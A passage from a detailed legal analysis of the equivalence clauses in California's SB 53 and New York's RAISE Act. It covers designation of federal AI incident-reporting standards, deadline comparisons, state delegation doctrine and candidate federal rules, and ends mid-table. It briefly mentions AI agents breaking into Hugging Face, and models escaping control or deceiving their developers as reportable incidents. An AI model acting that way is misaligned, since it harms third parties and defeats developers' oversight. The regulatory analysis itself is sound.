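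A company can prefer federal rules without asking Congress to preempt state law. Anthropic supported SB 53 although it wrote, in a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, that frontier AI safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level". It supported the state bill because it thought AI would keep advancing before Washington reached a consensus. Fortune reported that when Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark praised it and repeated that federal standards were important to prevent a patchwork. OpenAI's letter asked California to recognise outside frameworks, which is also different from asking Congress to displace state law. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California for more regulation, so its 2025 statements may not reflect its current position.

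None of these statements addresses the equivalence clauses directly. The text itself, however, invites several arguments that a supporter of preemption could make.

Morrison Foerster, which is broadly favourable to the clauses, notes that they give state officials "broad discretion" over how to handle overlap with federal rules. Neither a developer nor a federal agency can force a designation. If 20 states adopted the clause, 20 agencies would each have to decide whether to recognise the same federal document, and a developer would have to track all 20 decisions.

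The states also compare federal standards with different rules. California could designate a federal rule with a ten-day deadline if the rest of it were good enough, but New York would have trouble justifying the same decision. If only California designated the rule, a developer that had opted in under California's clause would report to the federal agency within ten days and to New York within three. A federal standard therefore has to satisfy the strictest state, at least approximately, to qualify in every state.

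That state could also reverse its position later. If New York's legislature shortened its deadline to 24 hours, the DFS office would probably have to revoke its designation of a 72-hour federal rule, even though federal law had not changed. Unlike an express preemption clause from Congress, these clauses produce uniformity only as long as every participating state continues to agree.

These arguments are right about uniformity, but it matters fairly little for incident reporting. Reports should be rare because most of the listed events are so serious, and companies would give much the same short account on either state's form. Differing state rules would burden companies mainly on frameworks, risk assessments and audits, which the California and New York clauses do not cover. A company that wants relief from those duties has good reason to consider the clauses inadequate, whichever agency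 administers them.

The business groups that negotiated over SB 53 had more specific complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In the parts of their letter that the committee reprinted, they objected that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The clause does not help with either problem. A federal standard that gave developers much longer to report would be unlikely to qualify as equivalent.

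Supporters of preemption also have to address the risk of a reporting gap. If Congress displaced the state laws before a federal reporting rule took effect, developers would not have to report to anyone in the meantime. The clauses cannot cause this gap, because the state duty stays in force until a developer has a designated federal standard to follow.

### Equivalence without a lower bar

Concern that equivalence would weaken protection began with Lehane's letter. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post about the letter by nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company chooses the least demanding set of rules. The safe harbor in the title is a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The post argued that the proposal targeted the core of bills such as SB 53.

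This criticism has some merit when applied to the letter. Lehane's test was whether a company had signed something, and he did not propose that anyone check whether the framework matched California's requirements or whether the company followed it. The enacted clause is much harder to exploit because a state agency has to find the federal standard equivalent or stricter, and a developer that fails to meet that standard violates state law. Some arbitrage is still possible through the word "substantially", or if Cal OES designates two federal documents and lets each developer choose the easier one.

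A more basic objection is that equivalence to a weak law is worth little. Newsom described SB 53 as a high bar. Americans for Responsible Innovation disagreed two months later, in a November 2025 paper. The group called the law a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework", and quoted Newsom's own remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". The paper considers SB 53 as a model for federal law and does not discuss the equivalence clause, so its arguments need some adaptation to apply here.

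The group identified four gaps in SB 53:

- **Verification.** The state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new version.
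- **Updating.** California's legislature can amend the law fairly quickly, but Congress can take years, so a federal version would need an agency with the power to adjust it.
- **Emergency response.** A developer that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

The point about standards concerns the frameworks, which the equivalence clause does not cover. The other three points are relevant to incident reporting to different degrees. Verification matters because a developer could conceal an incident. SB 53 lets the public report incidents too, but it does not provide for inspections, so a federal rule without inspections could still be equivalent. A federal rule with inspections would be stricter than the clause requires.

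Updating is the most relevant of the four. The group specifically wanted a federal agency to be able to change which incidents companies must report. The hack of Hugging Face shows why. A federal rule could have failed to cover it, as SB 53 did in the state's view, and still have counted as equivalent. California's legislature can expand the state's list, as the governor has recommended. If Congress had written the original list into a federal statute and preempted the states, correcting it would require another act of Congress.

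The states' 24-hour rule for emergencies gives the recipient of a warning no new power to intervene, and a federal standard could match it exactly. Americans for Responsible Innovation would want federal experts to have the legal authority to act on what they learn.

As long as Cal OES and the DFS office apply the test honestly, the clause prevents them from designating a federal standard that is clearly weaker than the state's own. But the test compares the federal standard with whatever the state requires at the time, and the history of both laws suggests that those requirements can be weakened. California's legislators shortened the list of reportable incidents in the same amendments that created the clause, and New York dropped its duty to have reasonable safeguards when it aligned with California. Someone who holds this third view should probably worry more about how strict the state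 rules are than about the wording of the equivalence test.

### Where the views part

The three views partly overlap. Newsom wanted both alignment and a high bar, and Anthropic preferred federal rules but supported a state law in their absence. No party has taken a position on every point below, so the table shows what each view implies for the clauses.

| | Route to a national standard | Federal preemption | No loss of protection |
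|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State agencies recognise suitable federal standards | Congress decides once for the whole country | State agencies, applying a strict test |
| What applies meanwhile | The state reporting rules | Ideally one federal rule, though preemption without one would leave a gap | The state reporting rules, preferably strengthened |
| What Congress would do | Set a standard that states can recognise | Set a standard and expressly displace state law | Go further than SB 53 and let an agency update the rules |
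| How much is covered | Incident reporting now, with other duties left to later legislation | All the main duties of frontier developers | Only duties for which the federal standard is at least as protective |
| What the state can still enforce | The federal standard, against developers that have opted in | Little or nothing within the preempted field | At least as much as it can enforce now |

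## Who decides that a federal standard is equivalent, and by what test

Cal OES decides whether a federal standard qualifies in California, and the DFS office decides in New York. A developer cannot decide this for itself, however closely a federal rule resembles the state's, and a federal agency cannot settle it by declaring its own rule equivalent. Courts only review the state agency's decision afterwards. The statutes identify the state rule that a federal standard has to match, but they leave the agency to judge how close the match must be.

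### The two agencies

Cal OES coordinates California's disaster response and already receives SB 53 reports. According to the Governor of California, the state's Government Operations Agency also consulted Cal OES on the November 2026 recommendations to expand incident reporting. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, Cal OES will have to compare federal standards with a list of incidents it advised on.

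The DFS office is part of a financial regulator and reports to the state's superintendent of financial services, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. Governor Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer at the department, as deputy director for implementing the RAISE Act, according to Beinsure's *New York opens AI office as Gov. Kathy Hochul weighs AI kill switch* (2026).

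The department has recent experience aligning state rules with federal ones. PYMNTS's *New York Moves to Align Stablecoin Rules With GENIUS Act* (2026) reported in June that the department had proposed a regulation to harmonise its framework for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, with new federal regulations. A designation under the RAISE Act would also start with a proposed regulation, but it would leave the state's own rule unchanged and add an alternative to it.

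### How an agency would make a designation

Cal OES would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, since section 22757.13 does not exempt it. It would publish the proposed designation with its reasons, accept written comments for at least 45 days and respond to them. It would then send the file to the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body that has 30 working days to review a regulation against criteria such as legal authority, clarity and necessity. That office could reject a designation that Cal OES had not properly explained, but it would not repeat the comparison between the federal and state rules.

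In New York, the State Administrative Procedure Act would require the DFS office to publish its proposal in the State Register and accept comments for at least 60 days. The office could also use its general power to adopt rules "as needed" (General Business Law section 1429, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) to define "substantially equivalent" before any federal standard exists, which would show federal officials what New York expects. Cal OES can only designate particular documents, so its view of the test would probably emerge from its reasons for a specific decision.

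SB 53 has no procedure for requesting a designation, but California's general rulemaking law lets any interested person petition a state agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. Within 30 days, the agency must either deny the petition in writing, with reasons, or schedule a public hearing on it. A developer could use this procedure to make Cal OES respond to a request for a designation, and an advocacy group could use it to ask Cal OES to revoke one.

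New York's administrative procedure act has no comparable general procedure. A developer can write to the DFS office to argue its case, or ask for a declaratory ruling on how an existing law or rule applies to it, but such a ruling would not create a designation.

### Challenging the decision in court

An interested person can ask a California superior court to declare a regulation invalid. The court would consider whether Cal OES stayed within its statutory power, followed the required procedure and had adequate support for its decision. In New York, a challenger would normally have four months to bring an article 78 proceeding, the state's standard action against an administrative agency. Challengers often combine it with a request for a declaratory judgment, as a group of doctors did in a Medicare case discussed below. Courts in both states generally defer to an agency's reasonable judgment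 on technical questions but decide for themselves what a statute means.

If the DFS office designated a federal rule with a 30-day deadline because it considered the rule's incident list unusually good, a challenger could argue that no reasonable agency would call 30 days substantially equivalent to 72 hours. If the office accepted an 80-hour deadline and explained why, a court would probably let the decision stand.

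A refusal is much harder to overturn because both statutes make designation optional, whereas Illinois's frontier AI law makes it a duty. A California court could order Cal OES to answer a petition it had ignored, or to reconsider a refusal made for an improper reason, such as believing that the federal rule had to require reports to California. It would be very unlikely to order the designation itself. A New York court would have even less to review if the DFS office had never acted on a developer's letter.

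Failure to revoke is easier to challenge, since the agency "shall" revoke once a federal document stops meeting the conditions. A court could readily order revocation if Congress repealed the federal rule, but if a federal agency merely changed the deadline, the state agency would still have some room to decide whether the new version was equivalent. A safety group would have an easier time bringing a challenge in California, where courts often let members of the public enforce a public duty, than in New York, where courts usually require an injury different from the one everyone else suffers.

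### What the agency has to compare

An agency would need to consider six elements of the state rules. The table draws on Counsel Stack's copy of section 22757.13 and on section 1422 as published in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

| Element | California | New York | What the text settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers within the act's scope | Does not say whether a federal rule can cover fewer |
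| Covered events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Makes these incidents the benchmark, but sets no tolerance |
| Start of the clock | Discovery, which is undefined | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Does not say whether a different trigger can qualify |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Fixes the benchmark, but not how far a federal rule can exceed it |
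| Content of the report | Four items, listed in the section | Four items, listed outside subdivision three | Includes the list in California's comparison but apparently not in New York's |
| Emergency notice | 24 hours | 24 hours | Includes the notice in the comparison, but sets no tolerance |

**Covered developers.** A federal rule might apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An agency could reasonably designate such a rule, expecting smaller developers to keep reporting to the state. But a smaller developer might declare its intent to follow the federal rule and then argue that it complied fully because the rule required nothing of it. The agency could prevent this by limiting the designation to developers that the federal rule covers.

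**Covered events.** A federal rule that required developers to report every theft of model weights would be stricter than both states' rules, which cover only thefts that lead to death or bodily injury. A rule that required a report on loss of control only after ten people had been injured would be looser, since both states require one after a single injury. The agency would have to decide whether such a difference affected the substance of the duty. This one clearly would, because developers would not have to report loss-of-control incidents that injured between one and nine people.

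A 48-hour federal deadline could produce later reports than New York's 72-hour deadline if the federal clock started only when the developer had confirmed the incident. Before comparing a federal deadline with California's, Cal OES would have to decide what "discovering" an incident means in the state's rule.

If a federal form did not ask whether the incident arose from internal use of the model, Cal OES could still find the report substantially equivalent, particularly if the developer's description of the incident would normally reveal this. The DFS office apparently would not have to address the omission.

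A single federal deadline of 48 hours would be shorter than both states' ordinary deadlines but would double the time allowed in an emergency, from 24 hours to 48. An agency that compared only the ordinary deadlines could easily miss this. A single 24-hour deadline would avoid the problem if the clock started no later than the state's.

### Stricter on one point and looser on another

Neither statute specifies whether a federal standard must be equivalent on each element or only as a whole. The statutes compare one set of "standards or requirements" with another, which slightly favours an overall judgement. The word "substantially" also suggests that small differences should not matter. But an unrestricted overall judgement would let an agency accept a serious gap in exchange for an unrelated improvement.

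Suppose a federal rule allowed 80 hours for ordinary reports, eight more than New York allows, but covered all thefts of model weights and required a detailed follow-up report. The DFS office could sensibly designate it. The state would receive some reports up to eight hours later, but it would learn of more incidents and have better information about them.

A federal rule that required reports within 24 hours but omitted deception of the developer would be a poor candidate for equivalence, because faster reporting of the other three kinds of incident would not make up for having no reports of the fourth. In California, a flat seven-day deadline with no emergency rule would also be a poor candidate. It is less than half the state's ordinary deadline, but faster reports about past incidents do not help someone in imminent danger.

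The most defensible approach would be for the agency to ask, for each kind of incident, whether an authority would learn of it much later, or not at all, under the federal rule. The agency could then accept small differences in timing or paperwork but reject gaps that defeat one of the purposes of reporting. This approach is an interpretation, and neither statute sets it out as a test. It has some support in California because SB 53 instructs that the law be construed liberally in favour of its purposes.

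### Three federal deadlines compared

To isolate the effect of the states' different deadlines, suppose that a federal rule covers the same developers and incidents as the state laws, uses the same form and includes the 24-hour emergency rule. Suppose also that its deadline runs from the moment a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and that California treats that moment as discovery.

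A developer reaches that point at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 November 2027, and nobody is in imminent danger. New York's ordinary report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 November, and California's on Tuesday, 16 November. The federal rule could set any of three deadlines:

| Federal deadline | Federal report due | Against California's 15 days | Against New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 3 November | Stricter by 13 days | Stricter by 24 hours |
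| 7 days | 8 November | Stricter by 8 days | Looser by 96 hours |
| 15 days | 16 November | Equal | Looser by 12 days |

Cal OES and the DFS office could both designate the 48-hour rule. Cal OES could also designate the seven-day or 15-day rule, but the DFS office would have to refuse both on any ordinary reading of the test. Seven days is more than twice New York's 72-hour limit, and 15 days is five times the limit.

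Under the seven-day rule, a developer that opted in under California's clause would report to New York by 4 November and to the federal agency by 8 November, but not to Cal OES. It would therefore file two reports instead of three. California and New York would have reached opposite decisions about the same federal document, and both would be right, because each must compare it with its own law.

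"Substantially" lets the DFS office accept a deadline somewhat longer than 72 hours, but the RAISE Act does not specify how much longer. A deadline of 80 hours would probably pass, and one of 96 hours is debatable. A deadline of three business days could also be a problem, because if the developer formed its reasonable belief at 9 a.m. on a Friday, the period would end on Wednesday, 120 hours later.

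A different trigger could also reverse the result for the 48-hour rule. If the federal clock started only when an internal inquiry confirmed the incident, in this example at 9 a.m. on Friday, 5 November, the federal report would be due on Sunday, 7 November, three days after New York's. A 48-hour deadline that runs from confirmation is as fast as New York's 72-hour deadline only if the developer confirms the incident within 24 hours of first having a reasonable belief that it occurred, and many investigations into AI agents would take longer.

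The same calculation gives more leeway in California. A seven-day deadline running from confirmation still meets the state's 15-day deadline if confirmation comes within eight days of discovery. If Cal OES interpreted "discovery" to mean confirmation, both deadlines would run from the same moment and the length of the inquiry would not matter.

### Tying state law to federal rules that can change

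A designation ties a duty under state law to a document that federal officials write and can later change. This raises an old constitutional question about whether a legislature has given its power away. *Some Interrelationships of Federal and State Law*, Clark's report for the federal Committee on Economic Security, treated a state's adoption of existing federal law separately from its adoption of future federal law. Adopting an existing text is usually less controversial because the state can read what it is adopting.

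*Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf, 2008) analyses the second kind, dynamic incorporation, in which one jurisdiction's law changes automatically when another's does. "Foreign" law here includes the law of another government within the same federal system. Dorf argued that dynamic incorporation can reduce the work of lawmaking, produce better rules and help governments to coordinate, but that it also delegates lawmaking power. The loss of democratic control grows as the arrangement becomes harder to revoke.

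State courts can be stricter about delegation than federal courts. In *Nondelegation in the States*, Silver (2022) found that state doctrine also covers far more than transfers of power from legislatures to agencies, the main focus of the federal debate. A clause that easily satisfies the federal constitution could therefore still be challenged under a state constitution.

#### New York's Darweger decision

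The most awkward precedent for New York's clause is a case about coal prices. During the Depression, federal law allowed the President to approve industry "codes of fair competition". In 1933, New York's legislature passed an act under which any such code became state law for business within the state once someone filed a certified copy with the secretary of state. Violating a filed code was a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $500 per offence.

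In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), a coal dealer in Binghamton faced prosecution for selling below a minimum price that a regional code authority had set. Chief Judge Crane wrote that the state law was "a mere shell" and that New York's legislature had unconstitutionally left national bodies to decide whether the trade needed regulation and what the regulation should be.

The RAISE Act's clause has one uncomfortable similarity to that law. A developer that breaks a designated federal standard violates state law, and a federal agency outside New York's control may have written that standard. But the differences matter more. Crane stressed that the 1933 legislature had not "created or appointed any agency representing the People of the State" to make rules. He accepted that a legislature could set a general principle and leave the details to its own administrators.

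The RAISE Act does this fairly clearly. The legislature itself required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and defined those incidents. The DFS office, a state body, must then compare a federal standard with that requirement and adopt a regulation before the standard has any effect, so filing a copy is not enough. Developers also choose whether to opt in to the federal standard and can withdraw, whereas the coal dealer had no choice about the code.

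#### Article III, section 16

The second ground in *Darweger* was that New York's constitution prohibits an act from making "any existing law, or any part thereof" apply by reference without inserting its text (New York State Senate, *Existing law not to be made applicable by reference*, 2014). The provision was section 17 of article III in 1935 and is now section 16. It is meant to stop legislators from adopting other laws by reference without understanding the consequences.

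The same court later read the provision more narrowly. A 1990 state law capped what doctors could charge Medicare patients at a percentage above the federal "reasonable charge". The federal government changed how it calculated payments in 1992, and doctors argued that the state could not tie its cap to the new figures. Judge Ciparick (1994), in *Medical Society v. State*, rejected the argument for a unanimous court. The court held that the prohibition applies only where a reference creates "substantive obligations or requirements", and that the state law already contained the duty and the cap, while federal law supplied only the amount.

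This decision helps New York but does not settle the question. The RAISE Act also contains its own reporting duty, but a designated federal standard could do more than supply a number. It might require a follow-up report that the state's rule does not, and a developer that had opted in would violate state law by not filing it. A challenger could call this a new substantive obligation created by reference.

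The state has two good replies. First, the act does not name any federal law, so the reference would come from a DFS regulation. Second, in an opinion to Health Commissioner David Axelrod (available from Cetient), the New York Attorney General concluded that section 16 restricts the legislature and does not prevent agencies from incorporating federal statutes and regulations. The Attorney General reasoned that agency staff can examine what they are adopting, and that notice and comment would quickly uncover hidden consequences. Such opinions do not bind courts, but the reasoning fits the purpose of section 16 well.

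The other reply is that guidance may not be "existing law" at all. In *Town of Islip v. Cuomo*, as reported by vLex, the court found a "basic flaw" in the claim that a regional waste treatment plan made under a federal statute was an existing law within section 16. By contrast, Crane had rejected the argument that the federal codes should be exempt because they were not laws in the strict sense. He emphasised their heavy sanctions, which voluntary federal guidance lacks.

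New York's constitution permits the state to define taxable income by reference to federal laws, as the heading of section 22 in vLex's *Article III. Legislature* indicates. A challenger could argue that other references to federal law need a similar constitutional provision. That argument would be stronger against a statute that adopted federal rules directly than against one that lets a state agency choose them.

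#### California's delegation cases

Older California cases also cast doubt on state laws that adopt future federal law. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the state's Supreme Court accepted that California could adopt existing federal rules by reference, but said that an attempt to adopt future ones was generally an unlawful delegation. The court took the same approach in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948). It read a state land law as adopting the terms of a treaty with Japan as they stood when the law passed, so those terms remained in state law after the United States ended the treaty.

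*Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) is more favourable. A proposed Alhambra ordinance would have tied firefighters' minimum pay to the average paid by the city and county of Los Angeles, so Alhambra's wages would have changed with decisions made elsewhere. The California Supreme Court held that this was not an unlawful delegation. A legislative body must settle the fundamental policy and provide adequate safeguards for carrying it out. One safeguard was that Los Angeles had to pay the wages it set, so it had reason not to make them excessive.

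SB 53 probably meets this test. The legislature chose which incidents developers must report and set the minimum standard, and Cal OES must apply that standard through a public procedure. *Brock* would be a bigger obstacle if Cal OES designated a federal rule "as amended from time to time" and did not review later versions.

#### Whether designation and revocation answer the objection

Designating one dated version of a federal document, rather than the document as later amended, largely removes the constitutional problem, because the state agency has examined every word that takes effect under state law. California's rules on incorporation by reference favour this approach, since they require a regulation to identify an incorporated document by title and date. The regulation must also specify which portions it incorporates, which would help Cal OES designate a single chapter of a longer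 document.

The disadvantage of a dated version is that state and federal duties can diverge. If a federal agency relaxed its deadline from 72 hours to seven days, a developer that reported on the sixth day would meet the current federal rule but violate the version the state had designated. The dated version protects the state's minimum standard, but the developer would have to track two versions of the same rule.

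A designation that automatically followed amendments would avoid that inconvenience, but the state would then depend mainly on the duty to revoke, which protects it only partly. Repealing a regulation normally requires the same public procedure as adopting it. In New York, this means a comment period of at least 60 days, during which a weakened federal rule would continue to replace the state's. The DFS office could act faster through an emergency rule if it could justify one, but neither statute requires an agency to monitor federal changes.

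The duty to revoke also doesn't cover changes that make a federal rule more demanding. Suppose a federal agency cut its deadline from 72 hours to 12. The rule would remain stricter than both states' rules, so neither state's agency would have to revoke. State law would then hold developers that had opted in to a 12-hour deadline that no state official had considered. They could avoid it by using their right to withdraw at once.

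Revocation therefore protects the public from a weaker federal rule, and withdrawal protects developers from a harsher one. The democratic loss is small by Dorf's measure, because developers can withdraw at will, the agencies can revoke a designation by regulation, and the legislatures can repeal the clauses. Courts in both states would probably uphold a designation of a federal standard as it stood on a particular date. They would have more reason to hesitate over a designation that automatically adopted every later federal change, especially if the state sought a penalty under a version its own agency had never reviewed.

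## What applies while no federal standard has been designated

Until a state agency designates a federal standard, frontier developers must file full state reports with Cal OES within 15 days and, from 1 January 2027, with New York's DFS office within 72 hours. As of early December 2026, neither agency is known to have designated one, and there is no known proposal to do so. The closest existing federal instruments each fail at least one statutory condition.

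### The default rule

With no federal document designated, developers have no federal standard they can declare an intent to meet. If a company wrote to Cal OES today promising to follow federal guidance, the letter would not excuse a late state report, and the clause would not make a breach of the guidance a breach of state law.

A large developer could still bind itself through its frontier AI framework, which it must follow and which must cover how it responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework includes a promise to notify a federal agency within 48 hours, breaking that promise could violate state law even though neither state has designated a federal standard. The developer would still have to report the incident to the state even if it notified the federal agency.

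Neither clause suspends the state duty while Congress or a federal agency works on a standard, and the state agencies have no deadline for designating one. The statutes give a developer no grounds to wait, though it might reasonably complain about building a reporting process that a federal rule could soon replace. SB 53's findings also make it hard to argue that the law implies a suspension. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes timely reporting as "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of risks to public safety.

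In an emergency, a report to a federal body can already count, because the appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice could be federal. A developer that warns the FBI within 24 hours about an incident that endangers lives may therefore have met the emergency rule in both states without any designation. It should still send the ordinary report to each state office.

The California section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office may send them to other governmental entities. But if a federal agency learns of an incident and forwards the details to California, the developer must still file its own report.

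### Where the two states stand

California's system has been running since January 2026. Developers report incidents through the Cal OES portal, and large developers also use it to submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The page that links to the portal does not mention a designated federal standard or a way to declare an intent to follow one.

That is weak evidence on its own, because a web page can lag behind a regulation. But a designation would also leave a public record at the Office of Administrative Law, which lists regulations awaiting its decision in *Proposed Regulations Under Review* and its decisions from the past 45 days in *Recent Actions*.

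Cal OES seems to have more basic work to finish first. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still offering California advice on early implementation choices, including how to triage information about AI incidents. An agency still working out how to sort incoming reports probably has not settled which federal rules would be equivalent.

Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports. The report should give the first official picture of how the duty has worked, though the law does not require Cal OES to discuss federal standards in it. New York's first report is due a year later and must cover "any developments relevant to the purposes of this article", according to the New York State Senate's text. A new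 federal reporting standard would presumably be one of these developments.

In New York, the absence of a designation means very little so far. The section that gives the DFS office its power to designate takes effect only on 1 January 2027, along with the rest of the RAISE Act. The state has spent the autumn of 2026 on preparations:

- On 21 September, Governor Hochul announced Marc Gilman's appointment, which gave the office its first full-time employee, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.
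- On 10 November, the state opened its registration portal for large developers, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes reported.

A large developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement lists the company's name, addresses and main owners, and three people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

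A disclosure statement is separate from a declaration of intent. It does not have to mention federal standards, and filing one does not change how a developer reports incidents. Developers would still have to register if a federal standard were later designated, because deemed compliance covers only the incident-reporting subdivision.

The default rule would continue to apply for months after a suitable federal standard appeared. If Cal OES published a proposed designation on 8 January 2027, the 45-day comment period would end on 22 February. California regulations normally take effect on one of four dates a year. To meet the 1 April date, Cal OES would have to answer the comments, get approval and file the regulation by the end of February. Otherwise the designation would take effect on 1 July, unless Cal OES could justify an earlier date. New York has no quarterly schedule, but its 60-day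 comment period would still delay a designation until at least March unless the office could justify an emergency rule.

### Federal instruments that might seem to qualify

The table compares the likeliest candidates with the statutory conditions on reporting standards and purpose.

| Instrument | Incident-reporting standard | Same events as the states | Aimed at catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
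| June 2026 executive order | None evident | No list of incidents evident | Partly, since it concerns security risks from AI |
| CAISI and related guidance | General advice without a fixed deadline | Only in part | Partly, depending on the document |
| CAISI agreements with companies | Mainly testing and research | No | Partly |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours, once the final rule takes effect | Only where they are also cyber incidents | No |
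| SEC incident disclosures | Four business days after the company finds the incident material | Only where they are also material cyber incidents | No |

#### The executive orders

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it directs several departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to take a more active role on AI risks. The firm considers the order consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary engagement with companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary regulatory regime for frontier models and says the order leaves the computing threshold to the NSA's director.

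A voluntary federal document could still qualify, because the clauses accept guidance. But neither firm's summary mentions any standard for reporting incidents. The order also instructs federal departments, so a developer could hardly "comply" with it. Agency guidance issued under the order would be a better candidate. However, the director could set a threshold above the states' 10^26 operations, which would leave some developers that owe state reports outside the federal regime.

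An earlier order, from December 2025, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin a process to decide whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that the FCC had not yet acted, and doubted that such a standard could displace state law without a clear delegation of power from Congress.

The FCC's project is intended to replace the state laws, but it could end up providing a way to comply with them. If the commission adopted a standard that covered safety incidents and a court then ruled that it did not preempt state law, the standard might still be valid as a federal regulation. California and New York could then designate it if it met their conditions.

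Neither order relieves a developer of its duties under state law. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and Wilson Sonsini noted in July that the federal government had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

#### Guidance from CAISI and agreements with it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary technical standards. The center's draft guidelines on misuse of foundation models have a purpose reasonably close to that of the state laws, because they address dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. But they focus on people who use a model to do harm, so they largely don't cover two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer without anyone's help. They also set no fixed deadline for reports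 to a government agency.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations track incidents and communicate them to those affected. It is advice for organisations that use or build any kind of AI, and a developer could follow it fully without reporting an incident to any public authority within 15 days, let alone 72 hours.

CAISI also makes agreements with individual companies. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to get access to new models for testing and research. OpenAI wanted such agreements to count under state law, but the enacted clauses do not list them. There are also good reasons not to read "guidance document" as including them.

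One such reason is the ordinary federal meaning of "guidance document". The White House budget office's 2007 bulletin on guidance practices defines the term as an agency statement of "general applicability and future effect", whereas an agreement with OpenAI applies to one company. Neither state has adopted the federal definition, but a court would probably find it helpful, especially because laws and regulations, the other two items on the list, also usually apply to a whole class of people.

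A designation is supposed to give every frontier developer a standard it can choose to meet, but a company that has not signed the agreement cannot perform it. If the terms are confidential, the public could not usefully comment on whether they match the state's rule. California also requires the agency to make available the text of documents it incorporates by reference.

This reasoning is weaker if the agreement is a standard one. If CAISI published a model agreement that required any developer who signed it to report the four kinds of incident within 72 hours, an agency could fairly treat the published terms as guidance and designate them. Only the published agreement would qualify, not a private version with different deadlines.

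#### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the closest match on timing, with a deadline almost the same as New York's. It will require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Large AI developers could well be covered, because information technology is one of the critical infrastructure sectors.

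The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline to finish it, and then set a target of May 2026. The rule's final wording matters fairly little to the equivalence question, because Congress fixed the 72-hour deadline and the focus on cyber incidents in the statute.

CIRCIA does not qualify because it focuses on cyber incidents. It may be stricter than the state laws on stolen model weights, because a substantial loss of confidential data can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. But if a model escaped its developer's control and injured someone without a cyber incident, the developer would have nothing to report to CISA. The same is true if a model deceived its developer during training. CIRCIA also aims to protect critical infrastructure from cyber threats in general, so it has much the same problem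 meeting the purpose condition as any other general rule on network intrusions.

CIRCIA also places the reporting duty on the organisation that experiences the incident. Under a rule of this kind, Hugging Face, if covered, would have had to report the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The state laws cover incidents involving the developer's own model, wherever the damage occurs. A federal rule that relies on victims to report could leave out the company that knows most about why an incident happened.

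CIRCIA has its own equivalence provision, which lets an organisation skip the report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. Reports to state agencies do not count, so a developer that owes reports to both CISA and a state must file them separately.

#### SEC disclosures

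The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents, generally within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Because the rule exists to inform investors, it fits the purpose condition less well than CIRCIA does.

The events also differ. The SEC's definition covers unauthorised occurrences that threaten a company's own information systems or the data in them, so it might not cover an agent damaging somebody else's systems. An injury to one person might be immaterial to a very large company, even though both states would require a report. A developer with no publicly traded securities may not have to make any SEC disclosure.

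California could perhaps accept a deadline of four business days, but the starting point is a problem because the period begins only when the company decides that the incident is material to investors. A company might know all about an injury and still need another week to make that decision.

#### Four reports on one incident

Suppose a publicly traded developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027, that intruders altered the weights of a frontier model that controls warehouse robots, and that a robot injured a worker as a result. Nobody is still in danger. The next day, the developer decides that the incident is material to investors. Assume that CISA's final rule is in force and covers the developer.

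| Recipient | Report due |
|---|---|
| CISA | 4 February, 9 a.m. |
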